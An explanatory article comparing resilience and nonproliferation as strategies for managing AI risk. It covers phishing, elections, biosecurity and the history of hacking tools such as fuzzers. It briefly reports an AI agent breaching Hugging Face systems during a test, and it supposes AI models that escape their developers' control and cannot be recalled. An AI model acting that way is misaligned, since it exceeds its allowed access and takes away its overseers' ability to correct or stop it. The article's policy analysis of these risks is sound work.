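# Resilience and nonproliferation as strategies for managing AI risk

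## What the two strategies are and where the debate began

Resilience and nonproliferation are two strategies for managing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as dangerous abilities spread from a few companies to many users. Resilience is the capacity, built before harm occurs, of a society or system to limit the harm, keep working under shock and recover. Nonproliferation limits how many actors can build, obtain or run powerful AI, through policies such as licences for developers, export controls on advanced chips and bans on publishing a model for download.

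In *Resilience*, the law scholars Marchant and Stevens (2017) illustrate the first strategy with a power company in a storm. The more resilient the company is, the fewer households lose electricity and the faster it restores supply to those that do. Nonproliferation resembles the control of strong painkillers. The law lets pharmacists dispense them only with a prescription, so patients still get them but few people can obtain them freely.

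Nonproliferation and resilience put their controls on AI in different places. In phishing, for example, a criminal sends a plausible email to trick someone into giving up a password. A government that relied on nonproliferation would restrict the models able to write such emails. One that relied on resilience would leave the models alone and push for better mail filters, browser warnings and staff training. Protection placed where an attack would do its damage, rather than in the AI model, is called downstream defence. The example comes from "AI as Normal Technology", the essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that gave the debate its present form. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked for a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud,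 so a rule inside the model will either obstruct honest marketers or let criminals through.

The argument is mostly about frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, and about what happens once others catch up with them. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models on servers they control and sell access, so they can refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, the numbers the model acquired in training, and run it on their own machines. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose makers also release the training data and code. Nonproliferation is concerned with the weights, because a developer who has published them can't recall the model or control its use.

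Whether a capability should be restricted depends partly on whether it helps attackers or defenders more, which is called the offence-defence balance. This balance is hard to judge in advance. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that tools for finding software flaws help both those who patch the flaws and those who exploit them. In biosecurity, it cites a study suggesting that offence already has the advantage and that AI may increase it.

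It also depends on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. Narayanan and Kapoor use this reasoning to argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about bioweapons is already online. That is an empirical claim, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. Even a good comparison made at release can go out of date, because users can train an open-weight model further and weaken its safety protections.

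### Four ways to govern a new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor took their starting definition of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who sorted the tools for governing emerging technologies by when they take effect and whether they lean towards permitting or prohibiting the technology.

| Tool | When it acts | Leaning | Marchant and Stevens's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permissive | A new chemical |
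| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibitive | Genetic modification of flu viruses |
| Liability | After harm | Prohibitive | A crash involving a self-driving car |
| Resilience | After harm, on plans laid beforehand | Permissive | Artificial intelligence |

Regulators who use risk analysis estimate a danger from the available data and then reduce it to an acceptable level. This suits a chemical that a laboratory can test, but when data are scarce, the estimate depends more on assumptions. Marchant and Stevens cite risk estimates for dioxins and furans that differ 1,600-fold on the same experimental evidence. Precaution means holding a technology back until someone has shown it to be safe, and losing any benefits it would have brought in the meantime. Liability makes those who caused a harm pay for it afterwards, provided a court can identify them and they still have money. Someone with lungs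 damaged by carbon nanotubes would have to show which of many manufacturers was responsible, perhaps decades later. Resilience, the least developed of the four approaches, covers monitoring for early signs of trouble, back-up systems, stockpiles and "kill switches" that disable a technology once it starts to do damage.

Definitions of resilience differ on when it acts. Marchant and Stevens class it as an after-harm tool because the plans, though made early, take effect only after something has gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor use a wider definition. They distinguish harms from shocks, such as the theft of a model's weights or a sudden open-weight release, and want to make shocks less likely to cause any harm. Bengio and colleagues count the screening of DNA orders as a resilience measure, although it stops an attacker before the attack. On this wider definition both strategies include prevention,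 but nonproliferation controls access to the AI, while resilience works on everything around it.

In 2017 Marchant and Stevens placed AI under resilience because they judged the danger from superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, to be too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits. They also wrote that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible, which is why they placed engineered flu viruses under precaution. Someone who believes that AI will soon help people to engineer such viruses could cite the same article in favour of precaution with AI.

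### The claim that AI will spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" for technologies on the scale of electricity or the internet, so the word does not imply a small effect. Their claim is about pace. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products, and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology into use. Methods can improve quickly while diffusion takes decades, because firms have to reorganise before they gain much.

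Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely registered in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they redesigned the whole building around the production line and then changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern beginning with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

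"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will be adopted most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Its example is a tool for predicting sepsis sold by the health-software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which improved its test results but didn't help doctors catch sepsis before they had begun treating it. Failures like this, along with regulation, make hospitals and similar institutions cautious.

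Narayanan and Kapoor's policy proposals follow from their view of how fast AI will spread. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates their thesis that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it, so society has many points at which to step in. They want regulators to concentrate on how people use AI, governments to gather better evidence about its risks, and resilience to be the overall approach to catastrophe. They reject nonproliferation as unenforceable and think it creates single points of failure, which are components or institutions whose failure alone brings down the whole protection.

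The forecast has done well enough on the economy. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, observed in May that American growth was average and unemployment still under 5%, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. The prediction about high-stakes settings looks weaker. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper from December, find that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had named the adoption rate as the thing to watch, because regulators could be too late to intervene if adoption were very rapid.

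### The dilemma

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that their policy of resilience is safe on every view of the future. If someone builds a superintelligence that its makers struggle to control, concentrating control of the technology might contain the danger, because a government can watch a handful of developers far more easily than thousands. Open-weight releases might unleash it. If AI remains a tool, the dangers come from the people using it: terrorists, hostile states, politicians undermining democracy, and companies exploiting their position. Concentrating the technology makes several of these dangers worse, because it gives a few firms and officials more power and leaves many products dependent on the same model with the same flaws. Spreading access reduces that concentration and gives defenders good tools.

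They argue that a government cannot solve this problem by compromising, since the same measure helps in one world and hurts in the other. They are equally skeptical of calculating expected costs and benefits, because no set of similar past events exists from which to derive the probability of an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' personal estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They advise governments to prefer policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false. By their own account, three of the four groups of resilience policies they propose pass this test. The fourth, which includes promoting open-weight models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend it, but cautiously and with readiness to change course.

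That last step is weaker than the rest of the argument. A government can reverse its policy on open-weight models, but it cannot recall weights that developers have already released. Someone who takes superintelligence seriously has good reason to say that allowing their release fails the robustness test, and that Narayanan and Kapoor have chosen a policy that suits the future they think more likely.

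People who expect the other future favour nonproliferation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats limiting the spread of advanced capabilities as important, to be achieved through export controls and security, but leaves open how to keep the benefits of wide access. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made nonproliferation one of three pillars of a national strategy in 2025, alongside deterrence and competitiveness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* takes a middle position. It combines resilience with delays and restrictions on capabilities that favour attackers, and warns that resilience should not excuse preventable risks at the source. Such a policy can include a targeted restriction, which limits one narrow hazardous capability, dataset or use while leaving general access open.

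### Attackers do not have to wait

Thompson, a journalist who admired the 2025 essay and accepted most of its economics, still worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he thought such dangers could justify extraordinary government powers over AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with "Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?", again for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The reply separated two arguments that readers had tended to conflate. Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast for jobs and growth on slow diffusion. Because an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption, they base their view of misuse on the offence-defence balance and society's ability to prepare.

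Access to a capability can spread in a day by download, while its productive use takes years. A criminal with a capable model can avoid some of that delay, having no staff to retrain and no regulator to satisfy. The 2025 essay had treated misuse separately, so this was a clarification rather than a retreat, but its authors had contributed to the confusion. In their September 2025 guide, they told readers not to worry so much about the speed of capability development because harm comes with deployment, but an attacker can deploy a new capability almost immediately.

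The clarification creates a problem for resilience, because defenders are mostly organisations, and the theory of slow diffusion describes organisations. A hospital has to find money for a new security tool, test it and train people to use it. If diffusion is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor say, it delays the hospital but not the attacker. They accept much of this. They write that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, as the early internet did when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. They propose investing in those places now. The case for resilience against misuse therefore depends on whether anyone makes these preparations and whether they give defenders enough of an advantage.

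They also concede that restriction has some value, since testing models before release could give defenders more time, but they doubt that restriction can gain more than a few months. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were describing a broad portfolio of defences in which resilience, the most neglected part, must become central.

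### What still divides the two sides

Much of the disagreement is about speed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best open-weight models roughly four months behind the best closed ones. Supporters of resilience take a gap like that as proof that restriction cannot last, but it also gives defenders about four months to prepare. The gap matters most to a policy that tries to restrict whichever capabilities are currently the most advanced. A policy could instead set a fixed-capability target, which means trying to restrict one level of dangerous ability however cheap it becomes to reach. Officials would then have more actors to watch each time the cost of training fell.

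It is harder to say how fast defences spread and how well they work. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well resilience measures work against AI risks, and many are still at an early stage.

Restriction also has drawbacks, which Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate by comparing it with nuclear nonproliferation. That effort took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation, even though enriched uranium provided a physical bottleneck. They think AI has no equivalent, so serious enforcement would lead to government control over what companies and researchers may publish. A supporter of nonproliferation can accept all of this and still think restriction would do less harm than one successful biological attack.

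Resilience assumes that harms are somewhat legible, meaning that people can notice and understand a risk early enough to act on it, and somewhat recoverable, meaning that society can repair the damage afterwards. The power company in the storm has both advantages, because customers report a blackout within minutes and crews can put a fallen line back up. But an engineered virus might circulate for weeks before doctors recognised it, and no recovery plan could reverse the deaths it caused.

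## How resilience is meant to reduce harm

An AI model that can write convincing fraudulent emails does no damage until someone obtains it, uses it against a target and succeeds. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the path from capability to damage into five stages: a developer creates a capability, people gain access to it, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. They call the second stage "diffusion", a word Narayanan and Kapoor use for the spread of AI into everyday use.

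Developers and governments can act on the first two stages by leaving a dangerous capability out of a model, training the model to refuse certain requests or limiting who may use it. Bernardi and colleagues focus on the later stages, where society adapts to the capabilities that exist, no matter who has them. They compare this with climate policy, in which governments cut emissions but also prepare for the warming that happens anyway. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject nonproliferation, they present adaptation as a complement to controls on the models.

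### Avoid, defend, remedy

The scheme has three kinds of adaptation. Avoidance makes harmful use rarer, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage once it has succeeded.

Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write personalised phishing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state. The company can make the attack harder to start by keeping staff names and contact details private. The threat of prosecution also counts as avoidance, because it mainly deters people from trying. If the emails arrive anyway, training and automatic warnings make staff less likely to give up their passwords. The company can also let only a few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets the designs, false documents planted among the real ones may mislead the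 buyer. For ordinary email fraud, Bernardi's shorter *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests insurance or compensation to return some of the victims' money.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same method to elections. Someone might use AI to impersonate a candidate, or to send each voter tailored false information about where and when to vote. The initial harm is that voters believe things they otherwise would not. The wider damage is an election result that differs from what voters wanted, and a loss of trust that can lead to political instability.

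To discourage election interference, governments could make it a crime, within the limits of free speech, and social media platforms could require proof that a human is opening each account. Defences include public awareness campaigns, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and records attached to a photograph that show its origin and edits. The remedies are an open investigation and, in extreme cases, a new vote. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections.

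Some of these measures could undermine others. If people come to believe that nobody can tell real recordings from fakes, a politician can dismiss a real recording as fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". An awareness campaign that taught voters to doubt everything would protect them from fakes but make such false denials more believable. Rerunning an election also works only if the public accepts the evidence of manipulation, and the manipulation may already have damaged the trust needed for that. Bernardi and colleagues offer the measures as ideas to evaluate and do not claim that they work.

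Bengio and colleagues focus more on keeping essential services running during an attack. A hospital can divide its computer network so that malware in one part cannot reach the rest, run its most important services on backup systems, and later rebuild from offline copies without paying a ransom. Such plans also depend on other organisations. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

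### The arithmetic of an attack

Narayanan and Kapoor describe phishing as a sequence of steps. The attacker scans social media for personal information, picks promising targets, writes each one a message, and uses stolen passwords to get into accounts. A defender who blocks one step can stop the attack even if AI has made another step easier.

To illustrate how much this can achieve, using invented figures, suppose each of the four steps succeeds half the time. An attempt's chance of getting through all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. AI then raises the success rate of the message-writing step to 90%. The company responds by adding a second login check, so stolen passwords work only 10% of the time. The attackers also make five times as many attempts.

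| Situation | Attempts | Chance of success | Break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step succeeds half the time | 10,000 | 6.25% | 625 |
| AI raises message writing to 90% | 10,000 | 11.25% | 1,125 |
| The login check cuts account entry to 10% | 10,000 | 2.25% | 225 |
| Attackers try five times as often | 50,000 | 2.25% | 1,125 |

The login check doesn't change the quality of the emails, yet it leaves the company with fewer break-ins than before the attackers used AI. But about 2.8 times as many attempts would bring break-ins back to the original 625, and five times as many would bring them back to 1,125. AI also makes each email cheaper to produce, so increases of this size are easy to imagine. The company would then also need something that limits volume, such as a mail filter that blocks a sender after the first few suspicious messages.

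Multiplying the four figures is correct only if success at one step is unrelated to success at the others. This assumption fails because attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of them are experts who succeed at everything and half are beginners who fail at everything. Each step still has an average success rate of 50%, but half of all attacks succeed, eight times the 6.25% that multiplying gives. A general-purpose model may also help with several steps at once. If it raised the success rate at all four to 90%, about 66% of attempts would succeed.

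Defences can also fail together. A second mail filter adds little if it misses the same messages as the first. Attackers also adapt, and one who encounters the login check might phone the help desk and persuade someone to reset the account. A control that works well against last year's attacks may therefore do much worse once attackers know about it.

The same reasoning appears in the debate about biological weapons. An attacker needs materials, equipment and skill, so one who gets some of the skill from a model still needs the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences to be where people buy materials, for example in screening DNA orders. However, while a bank can tolerate a 2.25% success rate for fraud and refund the victims, the same rate would be intolerable for attacks that could start an epidemic.

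### Adapting repeatedly

Because attackers adjust, Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle, and they define resilience as society's capacity to keep it going. People identify and assess the risks from new AI systems, find and compare possible responses, then put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work. Those measurements inform the next risk assessment. A mail filter, for example, is an adaptation, and resilience includes the researchers, money and institutions needed to produce the next filter when this one stops working. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on their work and proposes measurable indicators to stand in for such capacities, which can't be observed directly.

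The cycle can start before anyone is hurt. Developers can report large training runs, test models for dangerous abilities before release and share data on how customers use them. The American defence and health research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure from cyberattacks because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread.

In most precedents, however, people died before society adapted. Bernardi's shorter account gives the example of road safety, where deaths rose with the number of vehicles until about 1970 and then fell, although the number of vehicles kept growing. Manufacturers added seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, governments enforced speed limits, and attitudes to drink-driving changed. These adaptations worked, but only after decades of fatal crashes. Action on smoking also came decades after people widely understood the harm.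 Such slow learning suits dangers that come as many separate accidents, each of which leaves society able to learn from it.

Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create new difficulties faster than institutions can respond, and that some damage could become permanent if it goes unchecked even for a while. They recommend staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model so that others have time to prepare. They also suggest giving defenders the most capable systems while attackers have only the weaker ones that are publicly available. Both measures limit access temporarily so that people can begin adapting before it widens.

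### Which policies governments might regret

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their resilience policies into four groups, according to what the policies do and whether they would still help if AI became hard to control.

| Policy group | Examples | Effect if AI became hard to control |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building the capacity to respond | Research on AI risks, technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers, AI literacy | Still useful |
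| Warning and defence | Early-warning systems, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Spreading AI and its oversight | Open model releases, wide access to AI for defence, several regulators in place of one | Could make control harder |

The first three groups are called "no regret" policies because they would benefit a government in either future. Officials who understand AI could help stop a criminal from misusing a model, or help contain a model that no longer followed its developers' instructions. A free press is useful in almost any crisis, whether or not it involves AI.

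The label "no regret" is slightly too generous. All these policies cost money that governments could spend on something else. A more awkward drawback of encouraging defenders to adopt AI is that a power company using AI to protect its network may have to give the AI extensive access to that network. Anyone who fears that AI will become hard to control would want good evidence that the model was reliable before the government paid the company to install it.

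Open releases are a different kind of policy because they change access to the technology and leave the later stages of the chain alone. Bernardi and colleagues would not class them as adaptation, since adaptation takes the level of access as given. If AI remains a tool, open releases let small companies and independent researchers examine models and build defences without a large developer's permission. If a model pursued aims of its own, nobody could recall the copies already released. Having several regulators would add to the difficulty, because no single authority could order everyone to stop.

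The two groups of researchers also disagree about when openness should come. Narayanan and Kapoor count open models among the means of becoming resilient. Bernardi and colleagues treat openness as a benefit that society can enjoy more safely once it has adapted, so a government that followed their reasoning would build defences before encouraging the release of open models.

### Who has taken up the idea

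By July 2026 resilience had become part of the mainstream research agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition had covered research on assessing risks, developing safe systems and controlling them after deployment. The new edition added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing numbers of misuse incidents and malfunctions showed that prevention was not enough by itself.

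In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries have a self-interested reason to invest in resilience. Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", that some failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson expects AI agents to cause many such accidents as companies connect them to existing systems. The country that gains most from AI would then be the one whose benefits most exceed its losses from accidents, and that may not be the country that developed the technology first.

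Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up that acquires advanced AI later than the winner but eventually overtakes it because its costs from accidents are 5% lower. How soon that happens depends on how large those costs are relative to the benefits. In an invented example, AI brings the winner 100 a year in benefits and 98 in costs, so the winner keeps 2. A rival with the same benefits and 5% lower costs keeps 6.9, and its total gains overtake the winner's about seven years after the winner's start, even if the rival begins five years late. If the winner's costs are only 20, the winner keeps 80 and the rival 81, and overtaking takes about 400 years. Jackson's argument is therefore much stronger if accidents consume most of what AI produces, and he accepts that resilience matters less in more favourable worlds.

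His practical suggestions are mostly ordinary precautions:

- A person who lets an AI agent manage their money should keep a second account that the agent cannot reach.
- A company can cap how many orders an agent may place in an hour.
- Infrastructure operators should preserve the ability to work without AI, even if manual operation is less efficient.
- Data centres need a way to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off everyone else.

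Even a careful company may hesitate to pay for such measures if a careless supplier can still expose it to damage. Researchers noticed the same problem when American businesses considered protection against terrorism after September 2001. Jackson thinks collaboration between companies or government leadership could help.

In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI also called for an "AI resilience ecosystem", modelled on the standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams used in cybersecurity. It considered this essential whether AI turned out to be a normal technology or a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar argument for their no-regret policies. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that Wojciech Zaremba, one of its co-founders, would lead work on AI resilience at the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

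Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. The foundation also plans to spend $25 billion in the years ahead, but that figure includes research into diseases. The resilience programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and the safety of the models themselves. Bernardi and colleagues would not count work that changes how a model behaves as adaptation, so even the $130 million may overstate what the foundation is spending on resilience in their sense.

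OpenAI offers defenders access to its technology. In May 2026, it opened a specialised biology model to vetted developers and US government partners working on biological defence (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). This combines the two strategies, since defenders get a better tool but OpenAI decides who qualifies. In September, it committed $1 billion to help protect essential services from cyberattacks (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). That sum includes training, technical support and subsidised access to OpenAI's products, so it is not comparable with $1 billion in cash grants. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the commitment came as OpenAI faced more scrutiny after one of its AI agents breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

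Public programmes are much smaller. The UK government offered grants in May 2024 for research on how society could adapt to AI, as announced in *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. Twenty projects received up to £200,000 each, according to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, or at most £4 million in total. A further £5 million programme, described in SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, covers societal defences and research on misuse and human oversight of AI. In the United States, DARPA is paying for tools that translate old software into a programming language less prone to memory errors, a common source of security flaws.

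Bengio and colleagues attribute the shortage of funding for resilience partly to incentives. The benefits of resilience are spread across society, so a company that pays for it receives only a small share of them. AI developers also bear only some of the costs of the risks they create. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Societal Resilience Fund is worth $2 million, while pledges to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, total $500 billion over four years.

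## What the public release of hacking tools shows

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical evidence for resilience comes from computer security. For decades, people have been able to download free, powerful tools that find vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could use) and attack them with exploits (programs that use those flaws).

A fuzzer looks for vulnerabilities by feeding a program enormous amounts of random or malformed input and recording what makes it crash. When Barton Miller and colleagues tried this on 88 programs in the early 1990s, more than 24% of them crashed, according to *Raise or Check?* (2026). But random input seldom reaches code that runs only in unusual conditions. A symbolic execution engine can reach this code by treating the input as an unknown, as in algebra, and solving for the values that would send the program down each path. For example, if a flaw appears only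 when someone enters 48,213, the engine can calculate that number, which a fuzzer might never try.

Penetration-testing frameworks collect exploits for known vulnerabilities so that a security team can attack its own network and see how far an intruder would get.

### From SATAN to free fuzzing

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema put SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, on the internet. It scanned a network for well-known problems and explained how to fix them. The flaws were already public, but *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) reported that in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to find the information. It also quoted a trade newspaper that likened the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". Farmer said in *Interview with Dan Farmer* (Farrow, 2014) that his employer, Silicon Graphics, wanted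 him to drop the release, limit it to the company's customers or turn SATAN into a product. He left the company instead. The US government, which was then restricting exports of encryption software, did not stop the release.

*What SATAN Is* (1995) called the program a "two-edged sword" but pointed out that intruders already had more capable tools. The program's creators had such tools too but chose not to release them, so the public got a program that found security problems but did not break into systems.

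Farmer observed in 2014 that the internet had survived. Survival is a weak test, and it doesn't show how many break-ins began with a SATAN scan. SATAN also added less than the headlines suggested, since a similar scanner had already been online for two years, according to a post in *Summary: Satan-where to find it* (1995).

Developers later released more tools. H. D. Moore published Metasploit, a framework that includes working exploits, in 2003. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz open-source software for free, and by August 2025 it covered 1,320 projects.

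### The argument from precedent

In their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that fuzzers and symbolic execution engines have been "superhuman" for years, because they search for flaws on a scale no person could match. Both attackers and defenders could download these tools, but defenders also had deeper access to their own systems. A software company, for example, can read its source code and test a product before anyone else sees it. The tools became a standard part of defence, largely with defenders' funding, and security improved without restrictions on who could have them. Narayanan and Kapoor ask why language models, which build on the same tools, would call for extraordinary restrictions if society adapted to that earlier increase in capability without them.

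Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the transition was painful. Besides the teenage attackers, there were worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, which caused billions of dollars in damage. Narayanan and Kapoor think it plausible that government help with security could have reduced the losses.

This history shows that a society can live with such tools. It is weaker evidence that free release was the best policy, because browsers, operating systems and patching all improved over the same period, and there is no comparison case in which the tools stayed scarce. The argument also applies better to fuzzers than to exploits, which a criminal can use directly.

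### What published exploits did for attackers

Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7*, from May 2021, tested whether publishing exploit code early helps defenders or attackers. It covered almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020 and used scans from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first. Defenders also took longer to fix these flaws, an average of 63 days compared with 53 for the others, and rules for detecting attacks arrived later. Among vulnerabilities that attackers used, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, across six times as many organisations.

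Some of that gap may have nothing to do with publication. Researchers and criminals both favour flaws in popular software, so the same flaw can attract exploit code and attacks without one causing the other. Timing is better evidence, and an earlier report in the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* series found that detected attacks jumped fivefold when exploit code came out. Better detection is unlikely to explain this in general. If security firms had only started looking when the code came out, a backlog of unnoticed attacks should have shown up on the day a detection rule went live, but Volume 7 found that less than 0.2% of recorded attacks fell on that day. Kenna, which commissioned the work, sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it had some interest in the answer.

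Counts of exploitation can also wrongly include published exploit code. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026), 40% of the entries in a first count were only published exploit code. Correcting the error cut the number of flaws that attackers had apparently used before disclosure from 458 to 86. Researchers who repeated the error would find a link between publication and attack because they had counted published code as attacks.

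Attackers use released tools. Litvak (2020), in *Advanced Pasta Threat*, mapped their use in malware for the security firm Intezer. According to Information Security Buzz (2020), Litvak covered 129 tools and looked for users ranging from low-level gangs to state-sponsored groups. Intezer's *Turning Open Source Against Malware* (2020) found a steady rise in references to such tools across thousands of threat reports dating back to 2015. Recorded Future found unaltered copies of Cobalt Strike on 13.5% of the servers it identified in 2020 as being used by attackers to direct infected machines. Criminals obtained Cobalt Strike even though it is a paid commercial product. Metasploit was among the most common open-source tools.

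These figures show that released tools save attackers work, but not how many attacks would have failed without them. Familiar tools can also make attackers easier to detect. Recorded Future recognised the Cobalt Strike servers partly by their unchanged default settings.

Defenders can also learn from published exploits. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a system that turns exploit code into rules for detecting attacks in a company's logs. For 33 of the 37 vulnerabilities with a published rule of this kind, the exploit code came out first, by a median of 22 days. Automation could shorten this gap, which gives attackers time to use an exploit before a detection rule is published.

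To limit the damage, security researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the vendor privately and allow a fixed period, often 90 days, for a fix before publishing the details (Mosk, 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). This qualifies the claim that security improved without restrictions, because researchers routinely kept individual flaws secret for a while even though fuzzers were available to everyone.

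### What defenders gained

OSS-Fuzz has helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs since 2016, according to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026). *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions on 878 projects and found that a substantial number of bugs existed before the project enrolled and were found soon after. Fuzzing assisted by language models has exposed bugs that ordinary fuzzing missed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* reports that one of the 26 had been in OpenSSL, a library on which most secure websites rely, for two decades.

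Finding a flaw improves security only if someone repairs it. Kilian and Ingram (2026) acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz gives the maintainers of open-source software more work. But its reports are almost always genuine, whereas AI scanners often report flaws that don't exist. In July 2026 Google began attaching AI-written repairs to some OSS-Fuzz reports, with its engineers reviewing them during the trial.

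These totals don't measure how many attacks the repairs prevented, since fixing a flaw that no attacker would have found prevents nothing. Mosk's study comes closer to measuring this. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with Chinese technology firms that could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and took no longer to fix them.

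Attackers exploited these firms' vulnerabilities at about the same rate before and after the launch, with about 6.5 a month coming under attack within three months of disclosure. Using large firms outside China as the comparison, Mosk found that public exploit code grew by about two thirds, roughly as much as disclosures did. So the extra information did no visible harm, but the extra repairs did not visibly reduce attacks either. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction, and Mosk notes that any reduction should take time to appear, because attackers had developed many of their exploits before the launch. Attackers also had no access to Mythos.

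### How far AI resembles the older tools

Users of the older tools had to do much of the work themselves. Someone with a fuzzer had to set it up for each program, understand the crash and then write an exploit, which could take an expert weeks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) looked at finding and exploiting flaws separately. It combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the model turned a set of Firefox vulnerabilities into 181 usable attacks. Engineers with no security training had working exploits by morning, according to a summary of the findings relayed by VentureBeat.

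Epoch AI was less sure about the gain in finding flaws. In May, disclosures of serious vulnerabilities by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite researchers but saw no new kinds of flaw. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Even so, it can find flaws that fuzzers miss, such as a 27-year-old logic error in the OpenBSD operating system.

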